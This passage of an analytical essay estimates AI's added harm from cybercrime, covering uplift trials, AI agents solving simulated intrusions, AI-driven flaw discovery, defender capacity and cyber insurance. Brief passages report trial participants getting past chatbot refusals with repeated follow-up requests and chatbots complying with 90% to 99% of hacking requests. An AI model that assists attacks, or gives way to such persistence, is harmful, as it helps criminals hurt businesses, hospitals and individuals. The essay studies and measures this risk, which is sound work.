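The example with four 10% gains assumes that changing one factor doesn't affect the others, which is often unrealistic. If AI brings in beginners, the number of attackers rises while their average chance of success falls. Suppose 50 beginners join the 100 attackers in the example and succeed in only 1% of their attempts. The number of attackers rises by 50%, but successes rise only from 100 to 110.

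More attempts can also make a gang easier to detect, which lowers its chance of success. The factors can instead reinforce each other, because higher profits attract more criminals.

New attackers may also have switched from another kind of crime. If ten gangs move from attacking large firms to attacking small ones, counting only the added harm to small firms would overstate AI's effect on total harm.

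### Trials with people

Uplift studies can measure how much AI helps an attacker, without relying on expert opinion. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of them had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

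AI did not change the number of participants who completed an attack by a statistically significant amount. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical experience. Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this was not statistically significant either.

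The trial may have been too small to detect a useful effect. If each group had included 40 novices, and 20% had finished without AI and 38% with it, the 18-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 20 points. AI could then have nearly doubled the success rate without the result being statistically significant.

An increase in percentage points also can't be used in the formula without the starting rate. Going from 20% to 38% nearly doubles the chance of success, while the same 18-point increase from 60% to 78% raises it by only 30%.

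AI helped novices most with the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a gain in basic skills and motivation. That gain might affect the number of attackers more than the chance that each attack succeeds. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up requests. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access, so their models leave out refusals.

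Other comparisons suggest that beginners don't always benefit most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, that compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Still, the result supports the caution in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

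### Agents and later tests

The RAND trial was soon out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. People in the RAND trial had eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges.

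The researchers used simple prompts without any real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is strong evidence of what the agent can do, but the follow-up was not another trial with novices, and the targets had no active defenders. The news report *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) offers some support from outside the laboratory, describing a beginner who breached 14 companies with AI agents.

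Later tests were harder, and models still passed them. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult simulated network by December 2026. That network was hardened and had no attack path planted for the models to find, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

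In Hack The Box results from August 2026, teams with AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

The SaferAI estimates assumed AI that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and 12.5% of BountyBench, the best results available to SaferAI in October 2025. Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, models in December 2026 could handle tasks about eight times as long as in October 2025, compared with about three times as long under AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months.

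Murray and colleagues also modelled an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, which is probably closer to the models of late 2026. With Claude's estimates, this raised the most likely total in the ransomware scenario from $103 million to $196 million a year. The near-doubling suggests how much harm an estimate based on old test scores could miss. The $103 million can't be compared directly with the $102 million baseline, because the first is the peak of a simulated range and the second is a simple product.

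### Why test scores are not harm

To show why capability alone doesn't determine risk, Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three older chatbots with 100 realistic requests for help with hacking. The chatbots complied with 90% to 99% of the requests, depending on the model, and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate because the chatbots sped up known techniques without greatly lowering costs or allowing complete novices to carry out whole attacks.

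That judgement was about chatbots, and they warned that automation could change it. The RAND follow-up suggests that it has. Their wider argument still holds, because whether criminals adopt a tool depends on whether it saves money, reaches more victims, requires less skill or avoids detection. A test may even measure the wrong ability. They cite Cormac Herley, who argued that some scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, and an AI that writes flawless emails would be little use to those scammers.

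Research on an attack has outpaced its criminal use before. Researchers have spent over a decade on "adversarial examples", images altered slightly to fool AI systems, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the main technique to cause harm in a working system.

The estimate can depend heavily on how many attackers use AI. In the example with 100 attackers, suppose AI doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%. If all the attackers use it, harm doubles. If only 30 do, successes rise from 100 to 130, and harm rises by 30%. Murray and colleagues calculate the added harm as if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI, so their estimates are closer to what AI could add than to what it has added.

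The best objection to this argument is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so broad testing gives useful early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors. Tests are still worth running for early warning, especially if they also measure what attackers can do with existing tools and no AI. However, the scores depend on the test settings, since AISI found that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear.

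### The disappearing no-AI baseline

The harm without AI gets harder to estimate each year, because old data stop describing current crime and new data include AI's effect.

Old data can become misleading very quickly. In the surveys Murray and colleagues used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by 46% between 2024 and 2025. An analyst can try to project an older baseline forward, but small differences in the assumed growth rate soon matter. Here are two projections of losses reported to the FBI, starting from $10.3 billion in 2022. One uses 20% growth a year, the slowest since 2019, and the other uses the average of 36%:

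| Year | At 20% growth | At 36% growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.4 billion | $14.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2025 | $17.8 billion | $25.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2028 | $30.8 billion | $65.2 billion | $34.4 billion |

Actual losses in 2025 were $20.9 billion. AI and everything else that changed added $3.1 billion to losses if the slower projection is the baseline, but reduced them by $5 billion if the faster one is.

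New data has a different problem because it already includes any harm AI has added. If observed harm is $24 million, the harm without AI would have been $20 million if AI raised it by 20%, or $16 million if AI raised it by 50%. The analyst has to know how much AI raised harm to calculate the baseline, so the baseline provides no independent information about that increase.

Comparing criminals who use AI with those who avoid it doesn't easily show how much harm AI adds. Those who avoid it may be less ambitious or attack different victims, and some will use tools that other people wrote with AI. A trial can withhold AI from half its participants, but this shows how people work today without a tool they may have come to rely on. If AI had never existed, they might have learned to do more themselves.

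Researchers can instead compare new systems with a fixed older one. RAND's two studies allow a rough version of this, since agents from April 2026 attempted the same challenges as people using chatbots from August 2025. This comparison shows what has changed since the older system, but leaves out any harm the older system already added.

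## Do defenders absorb an increase in attacks?

The SaferAI models leave out how defenders respond, so they may overstate the harm AI adds. A 20% increase in attempts raises harm by 20% only if the same share of attempts succeeds and each success does as much damage as before. Defenders can absorb some of the increase by blocking attempts automatically, catching intruders sooner, or recovering without paying a ransom.

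### Blocking, containing and recovering

Blocking attacks takes less work than responding to intrusions. An email filter needs little more than extra computing power to scan another million phishing emails. If it misses one in 10,000, 100 of them reach inboxes, and if one in 100 of those fools somebody, the result is one more intrusion. Specialists could then spend weeks tracing where the attackers went, removing them and rebuilding the affected machines.

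Defenders have absorbed a lot of phishing this way. Email phishing began only 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, down from 22% in 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary of its yearly report, credits better automated controls. But a share can also fall because other methods have grown, and criminals did turn to phone calls, which email filters can't check. Voice phishing rose to 11% of intrusions. Fake texts and calls succeed 40% more often than phishing emails, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which summarises the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR).

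Catching intruders sooner depends much more on people, and attackers have become faster too. In 2022, criminals who had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group may still need hours or days to do damage, but defenders can no longer treat the first alarm as minor and return to it later.

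More ransomware victims now recover without paying, as falling payment rates show. Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) cites Verizon data in which 69% of victims did not pay. According to Kutscher, gangs have responded by destroying backups and attacking the systems that run many virtual machines at once, so victims must either pay or rebuild.

### A simple queue

A company can add computing power to a filter in minutes, but it can't add experienced investigators that quickly. Imagine a response team that handles one incident at a time, needs a day for each on average and is busy 80% of the time. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the team starts on a new incident:

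**average wait = average time per incident × share of time busy ÷ share of time free**

When the team is busy 80% of the time, the wait is 1 day × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 days. If incidents rise by 20%, the team is busy 96% of the time, and the wait becomes 1 day × 0.96 ÷ 0.04, or 24 days. The wait is six times as long because the team has only a fifth of its former free time to catch up after a busy week.

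The formula assumes that incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take little time to handle but a few take very long, and that the team handles them in order without abandoning any. The 24-day figure is a long-run average that would take years to reach, and real teams would work overtime, put urgent cases first or call in outside help long before then. But incidents often arrive in waves, for example when one flaw exposes thousands of companies on the same day, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

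The effect of a 20% rise depends on how busy the team already is. Here is a team that starts at 50% and faces the same percentage increase four times:

| Rises of 20% so far | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 day |
| One | 60% | 1.5 days |
| Two | 72% | 2.6 days |
| Three | 86% | 6.4 days |
| Four | More than 100% of its capacity | Grows without limit |

Defenders could cope with 20% more incidents at the time of the first two rises because they had spare capacity. An analyst who had seen only those rises wouldn't know how much capacity was left, so they couldn't conclude that defenders can still cope with such an increase.

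AI could also help defenders absorb an increase. If it cut the average time per incident by a sixth, the team that was busy 80% of the time could handle 20% more incidents without being any busier.

### How quickly defenders find intruders and fix flaws

Patching records show something like this pattern on a large scale. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion records of these flaws on organisations' systems. A flaw counts once for each place where it appears:

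| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws to fix | 68.7 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open after 28 days | 31 million (45%) | 80 million (27%) | 184 million (35%) |
| Fixed within 28 days | 38 million | 216 million | 343 million |

Between 2022 and 2024, defenders' workload more than quadrupled, yet they left a smaller share of flaws open. In 2025, the workload grew by another 78%. Defenders fixed 59% more flaws within four weeks than in 2024, but the number still open more than doubled. Some of these figures are calculated from Abbasi's percentages and totals.

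Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells tools for this job, and argues that only automated patching can close the gap. The workload would also appear to grow if Qualys covered more computers. Wider coverage alone wouldn't explain why the share of flaws left open rose, though a change in the mix of customers could. According to the security company runZero, Verizon's report suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, since even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of these flaws in the first week. Four years of data can't establish a theoretical limit, especially for work that automation might change.

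Three of the four measures below also got worse in 2025, although victims detected more of the intrusions themselves:

| Measure | Latest | Year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time intruders go unnoticed | 14 days | 11 days | Mandiant |
| Intrusions that victims detect themselves | 52% | 43% | Mandiant |
| Median time to fix a known-exploited flaw fully | 43 days | 32 days | Verizon |
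| Known-exploited flaws that organisations fixed fully | 26% | 38% | Verizon |

The Mandiant figures come from Kutscher, and the Verizon figures come from the security community site CISO Platform. Abbasi gives a much shorter median time from detection to repair, which stayed at 9 days. The 9-day figure probably measures repair time for each machine separately, while the 43-day figure measures the time until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere.

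The 14-day median is still far below the 146 days of 2015, but better detection may not explain all of the drop. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it locks the victim's files, so gangs that work faster also shorten the median. Spies try to stay hidden, and the median in espionage cases was 122 days, so a larger share of these cases would lengthen the overall median even if defenders were no slower.

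Attackers often exploit a software flaw before the vendor releases a patch. Mandiant puts the mean time from patch to exploitation at −7 days for 2025, counting only flaws that were exploited. A few very early attacks can pull this mean down, so attackers may not typically have had a week's head start. For example, the mean would also be −7 if attackers first used nine flaws 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. Because the mean is negative, attackers must have exploited at least some flaws before a patch existed, and faster patching can't stop those attacks.

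Software flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches in Verizon's report and 32% of intrusions in Mandiant's. In Verizon's data, they overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. In its press release, Verizon emphasises that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But its researchers attribute the rise more to defenders falling behind on patches, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Kutscher likewise doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so neither report covers the effects of the stronger models of 2026.

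### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

*100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that software makers and researchers had published 100,222 flaws that year by 13 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A specialist at the security company VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searches account for most of the increase. In June, forecasters at FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, had expected about 66,000 for the whole year. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that they attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws and saw no broad decline in software quality.

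Finding an old flaw makes everyone safer if users install the fix before attackers learn about the flaw, but it can help attackers if they don't. An AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and the flaw became public in February 2026. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more were within a week, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which shows them what the patch repaired.

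Google counted 141 flaws that became public and were under attack within the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year's total would be about 212, a rise of two thirds. VulnCheck, using a broader count, found that the share of published flaws that were exploited had stayed at about 1.4%. At a constant share, the number of exploited flaws would still double if the number of published flaws doubled. The tracking site Zero Day Clock warns against calculating this share at all, because part of the growth in published flaws comes from a rule change that lets more organisations register them.

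The best-documented effort to use AI for defence is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model. On 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, of which its public ledger marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". The result looks less extreme with a fairer denominator:

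| Compared with | Number | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All possible flaws | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Flaws that reviewers had confirmed | 6,009 | 3.6% |
| Flaws marked as disclosed | 5,087 | 4.3% |

The last two numbers come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

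Defenders are now short of people who can judge vulnerability reports. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was limited by how many findings its people could check. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. AI-written reports used to waste his time because many described flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that they are now mostly good and very numerous. Each one takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer, while the repair is usually quick. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, curl's developers had judged that 19 did not describe security flaws and that six did, all minor. Some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs worth fixing.

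AI can also write patches, but about half of AI-written security patches don't work, according to research that Bressers (2026) discusses with a co-author in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Someone, often a volunteer on a project with little money, therefore has to check each patch. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that AI coding tools are adding to the same reviewers' work. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding flaws, has paused new submissions to one for open-source software because people were finding flaws faster than they could be fixed, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

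From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic argues that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so a long silence no longer keeps them secret. That is a good reason for a shorter deadline, but it doesn't give developers more hours to fix flaws. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and says it will include a patch or workaround where possible, and agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending many reports.

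Once a patch exists, administrators still have to install it. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle (Slashdot, *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026). In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator. Hendrix and Faler take these outages as a sign that hurried patching is breaking things. If so, AI has added harm that crime counts would not include.

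### Who lacks the capacity to respond

Few organisations can hire 1,000 contractors. In Verizon's data, 96% of ransomware victims were small and medium-sized businesses, so most victims have to recover with limited staff and money. A shop with no security specialist may not notice an intruder until its files are locked. The 96% figure doesn't show that small firms are more likely to be attacked than large ones, because nearly all businesses are small or medium-sized.

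Hospitals can't easily switch off a scanner or a records system to install an update while staff are treating patients. Patients can also die when recovery is delayed, as the research on deaths during ransomware attacks suggests, so the same wait may do far more harm at a hospital than at a law firm.

Local governments compete with banks for security specialists, usually while offering public-sector pay. Organisations in poorer countries also compete with employers abroad, and many have to buy security products at prices set for richer customers. If AI leads large companies to hire more responders, these groups could find it harder to get help even if criminals attack them no more often.

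There is much less evidence on these organisations than on large companies. Lukosiute and colleagues list under-resourced government agencies and organisations in developing countries among the potential victims for whom researchers still need to work out AI's net effect. Existing measures probably make the average defender look better than it is, because an organisation usually appears in Mandiant's figures only if it could get expert investigators, and in patching data only if something scans its computers.

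### Does AI favour defenders overall?

There is a strong case that defenders eventually will. Developers can run AI on their code before they release it, and attackers can never exploit a flaw that was removed before release. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects this to make software harder to attack than ever, but warns of a "critical window of risk" until then. deSouza was writing for Google Cloud, which sells security services. Lukosiute and colleagues also think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial.

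That could be true for the average organisation while total harm still rises, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, half against well-defended organisations and half against poorly defended ones, and 10% succeed against each. AI then cuts the success rate against the well-defended half to 2% but raises it to 14% against the rest:

| | Attempts on well-defended targets | Attempts on poorly defended targets | Total successes |
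|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| With AI, same targets | 500 | 500 | 80 |
| With AI, after attackers switch | 100 | 900 | 128 |

AI would reduce successful attacks by 20%, to 80, if the attackers kept the same targets, but increase them by 28%, to 128, if they moved 400 attempts to the easier targets. The reduction disappears once they move about 167 attempts, a third of those they used to make against well-defended organisations. The harm also depends on the victims, since 128 thefts from small shops could cost less than 80 from banks, while 128 attacks on hospitals could be much worse.

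Some defences reach everyone, which limits this effect. When an email provider improves its filter or a browser updates itself, a village school gets the same protection as a bank without hiring anyone. AI is most likely to favour defenders overall where fixes arrive automatically. It helps them less with equipment that somebody has to update by hand, which attackers already target. In the first eight months of 2026, 14% of the exploited flaws in Google's count were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network.

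## Does insurance absorb an increase?

When an attack gets past a company's defences, an insurer may pay most of the cost. That can keep the company in business, but it spreads the loss across thousands of customers, whose premiums fund the claims. If AI leads to more attacks, claims go up first and premiums follow. An estimate of AI's added harm therefore has to include the whole loss, including the part insurers pay.

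Insurance can also change the size of the loss. Many policies include help from investigators and lawyers, which speeds up recovery, and insurers can turn away customers with poor backups or weak logins. But *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a report from the Financial Stability Institute and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, warns that some firms may rely on insurance instead of improving their security, and mentions the concern that insurance encourages victims to pay ransoms.

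### What a policy pays

A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sub-limit is a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Exclusions are losses that the policy doesn't cover.

Suppose a firm's policy has a $50,000 deductible, a $1 million limit and a $100,000 sub-limit for fraud. If a ransomware attack costs $1.3 million, the firm pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the firm pays the remaining $250,000. If an employee pays a fake $500,000 invoice, the insurer pays only $100,000 and the firm loses $400,000.

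Common exclusions include war, hostile acts by states, physical damage and failures of the power grid. Some insurers also refuse claims from firms that didn't maintain adequate security, according to the *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators. Policies that cover supplier outages often do so only for suppliers they name.

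For firms with cover, insurance usually pays most of the loss. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis analysed 5,500 claims from 2013 to early 2026 and found that insurance adequately covered 90% of firms' average direct losses. Willis has an interest in this finding because it earns money by arranging insurance, and an average is a poor guide to the largest losses. Currat and colleagues cite an informal estimate that even a large corporation can buy only about $750 million of cover, far less than the $2.87 billion that UnitedHealth attributed to the attack on Change Healthcare.

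### Who has no cover

Most small firms don't buy cyber insurance. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate by Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, that 60% to 70% of large corporations in North America and Europe buy it, but only 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized firms do. They also cite a survey in which 34% of executives at the smallest businesses didn't know that cyber insurance existed.

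Beinsure's *Cyber insurance adoption reaches record 70% as AI risks grow* (2026) gives a much higher figure from a survey of American businesses by the insurer Travelers. The survey may have reached larger firms, or some owners may have counted a small addition to their general business policy as cyber cover.

Fraud makes up 85% of the losses that victims report to the FBI, and cyber insurance often covers little or none of it. Individuals seldom have cyber insurance, so most fraud victims depend on their bank for a refund. Companies' standard cyber policies often exclude or sharply limit fraud in which an employee sends money to a criminal, so firms need a separate crime policy to cover it.

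By a rough calculation, insurers cover only about 2% of losses and response costs. Worldwide cyber premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). If insurers paid out half of that, they covered about $8 billion of the $400 billion total that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate. Currat and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 1%.

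If AI raised those losses by 20%, the world would lose another $80 billion a year. Insurers would pay about $1.6 billion of it if claims rose in proportion. They could probably afford that amount, which equals 10% of their premiums. The other $78 billion would fall on victims, banks and anyone else who bears the cost now.

### A portfolio of 10,000 policies

Imagine an insurer that sells 10,000 policies for $10,000 each and so collects $100 million a year. In an ordinary year, 5% of customers make a claim, and each claim costs $100,000. The insurer pays $50 million, a loss ratio of 50%. Suppose it also spends $30 million on staff, sales and other expenses:

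| | Claims | Cost of claims | Loss ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 500 | $50 million | 50% | $20 million |
| 20% more claims | 600 | $60 million | 60% | $10 million |
| Ordinary year plus one shared software failure | 1,500 | $150 million | 150% | −$80 million |

The insurer can bear a 20% rise, although its profit halves. If the rise lasts, the insurer will probably charge more. It would need a premium of $12,000 to return to a 50% loss ratio, so customers would pay an extra $20 million a year to cover an extra $10 million in claims. Competition might keep the premium increase smaller.

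In the last row, a flaw in software that many customers use lets criminals attack 10% of them at once, and the insurer loses as much as it earns in four ordinary years. If attacks on different customers were independent, chance alone would rarely move the number of claims by more than about 44 from the expected 500, and selling more policies would make the loss ratio steadier. A shared flaw removes that protection because an insurer with ten times as many customers would have ten times as many victims.

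Real customers share a lot of technology. Three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025, according to Currat and colleagues.

Insurers pass much of this risk to reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers. Under the most common arrangement, a reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims. If the insurer in the example passed on half of its premiums and claims, it and the reinsurer would each lose $40 million, and the combined loss would still be $80 million. The five largest reinsurers hold about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), so the same few companies would bear much of the loss from an event that hit many insurers.

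Investors take on some risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them interest but cost them their money if a specified disaster happens. Figures from the rating agency Fitch in *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) imply that cyber catastrophe bonds total only about $900 million.

### The ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021

The surge in ransomware during the pandemic tested how insurers cope with a rapid rise in claims. American data show what happened:

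| Year | Policies in force | Average premium | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.31 million | $680 | 45% |
| 2020 | 4.02 million | $690 | 67% |
| 2021 | 3.75 million | $1,290 | 66% |
| 2022 | 3.91 million | $1,860 | 43–48% |
| 2024 | 4.37 million | $1,620 | 49% |
| 2025 | 5.84 million | $1,280 | 53% |

The policy counts come from the NAIC, and the average premiums are its premium totals for American insurers divided by these counts. The first two loss ratios are the NAIC's averages for the 20 largest insurance groups. *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022* reports the ratios for 2021 and 2022, which come from AM Best, an agency that rates insurers. The last two ratios cover the whole market. Because the ratios don't all cover the same insurers, small differences between years mean little.

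In 2020 the loss ratio rose by half while prices hardly moved, so insurers bore most of the increase in losses. They then passed it on to policyholders through higher premiums. *Ransoming the Insurance Industry* (Banham, 2023) reports that premiums in the third quarter of 2021 were on average 96% higher than a year earlier. American insurers collected 75% more in premiums in 2021 than in 2020, from 7% fewer policies.

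Insurers also raised deductibles, capped ransomware payouts below the policy's overall limit, and began to demand controls such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A firm that paid twice as much for a policy with a higher deductible bore much of the increase in losses itself.

AM Best credits the recovery in 2022 to higher prices, stricter selection of customers and a fall in ransomware attacks. The security requirements may have prevented many attacks on insured firms, but ransomware fell at the same time, so these totals can't show how many. Profits returned, more insurers competed for customers, and prices began to fall. By 2025 worldwide prices were 22% below their mid-2022 peak, according to figures from the broker Howden cited by the NAIC.

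Insurers therefore absorbed the surge for about a year. The surge was also a bigger shock than a 20% rise in claims, which would raise a 50% loss ratio only to 60%.

### The market in 2026

Loss ratios are rising again, but this time prices have kept falling. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the American loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, and that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row.

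Price cuts can raise a loss ratio without any increase in crime. If every premium had fallen by 8% in 2025 and claims had cost the same as in 2024, the ratio would have risen from 48.7% to 53%. But the cost of claims did rise by roughly 15%, from about $3.4 billion in 2024 to $4 billion in 2025, estimated by multiplying American insurers' premiums by the loss ratio.

Some of that rise came from the insurer Beazley moving a block of business from an offshore company to an American one. Without that move, total premiums were basically flat, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Beazley's American loss ratio was 16%, so the move probably lowered the market's average loss ratio.

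The trend also depends on the size of the customer. Hinton gives figures from the insurer Chubb, which the NAIC cites:

| Chubb's customers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies: claims per 100 policies | 15 | 10 |
| Large companies: average claim | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Small and midsize companies: average claim | $215,000 | $142,000 |

For large companies, the number of claims per policy fell by a third, but the cost per 100 policies rose from about $33 million to $44 million. An analyst who looked only at claim counts would wrongly conclude that losses fell. A few very large claims could account for much of the change in the average. Currat and colleagues attribute the higher cost of large claims to business interruption, data breaches and privacy lawsuits, among other causes. They don't identify how much of that higher cost AI caused.

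Rating agencies disagree about where prices are heading. An AM Best analyst said in June that prices were falling faster, according to Reinsurance News. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, which uses data up to July, finds that American price cuts are slowing. S&P considers a gradual return to price rises more likely than a repeat of 2021, when insurers had to raise prices sharply. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that by September customers were finding further reductions harder to get.

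### What insurers expect from AI

Most cyber policies did not exclude AI risks as of June 2026, according to Currat and colleagues. The reinsurer Munich Re considered the AI risks in ordinary cyber policies manageable and saw no need for broad exclusions. If a criminal uses AI to write a phishing email that leads to ransomware, the insurer will usually treat the attack like any other.

Insurance is less certain to cover harm from a company's own AI. A customer might sue because a chatbot gave false advice, or an attacker might corrupt the data a company uses to train a model. Policies often don't mention such cases, a problem insurers call "silent AI". Some insurers now sell explicit cover. Axa XL offers a generative AI addition to its cyber policy, and Munich Re has a separate product for AI risks.

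Insurers and supervisors are more worried about frontier models that find software flaws. Currat and colleagues warn that criminals with a model like Anthropic's Mythos could cause thousands of claims at once, though companies that use such models for defence could become more attractive to insurers. Fitch expects new flaws to outpace repairs in the near to medium term. S&P describes AI as a "force multiplier" for attackers, but credits AI-driven defences with limiting the size of losses so far.

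Falling prices are limited evidence that insurers don't expect AI to add much harm. Insurers lose money if they are wrong, but cyber policies usually last a year, so an insurer can raise prices after claims increase and doesn't need to predict what AI will do in three years. Competition also pushes prices down regardless of an insurer's own forecast, because a company that charges for a risk its rivals ignore may lose customers.

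### Claims as a baseline

Claims per policy are a better guide to crime than the number of complaints, because insurers know how many policies they have sold. But they can mislead if the mix of policies changes. American insurers reported 20% more claims in 2025, while the number of policies rose 33%. Claims per 1,000 policies therefore fell from 10.7 to 9.6, which looks like a 10% improvement.

Most of the new policies were endorsements, small amounts of cyber cover that insurers add to another policy. These produce very few claims. Primary policies cover cyber losses from the deductible upwards, and excess policies pay only after a primary policy reaches its limit. The NAIC's figures for 2024 make it possible to estimate a claim rate for each type and apply it to the policies of 2025:

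| Type of policy | Claims per 1,000 policies, 2024 | Policies, 2024 | Policies, 2025 | Claims expected in 2025 at the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 17 | 1.82 million | 2.06 million | 34,200 |
| Excess | 102 | 0.14 million | 0.08 million | 8,100 |
| Endorsement | 0.9 | 2.41 million | 3.70 million | 3,200 |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.37 million | 5.84 million | 45,500 |

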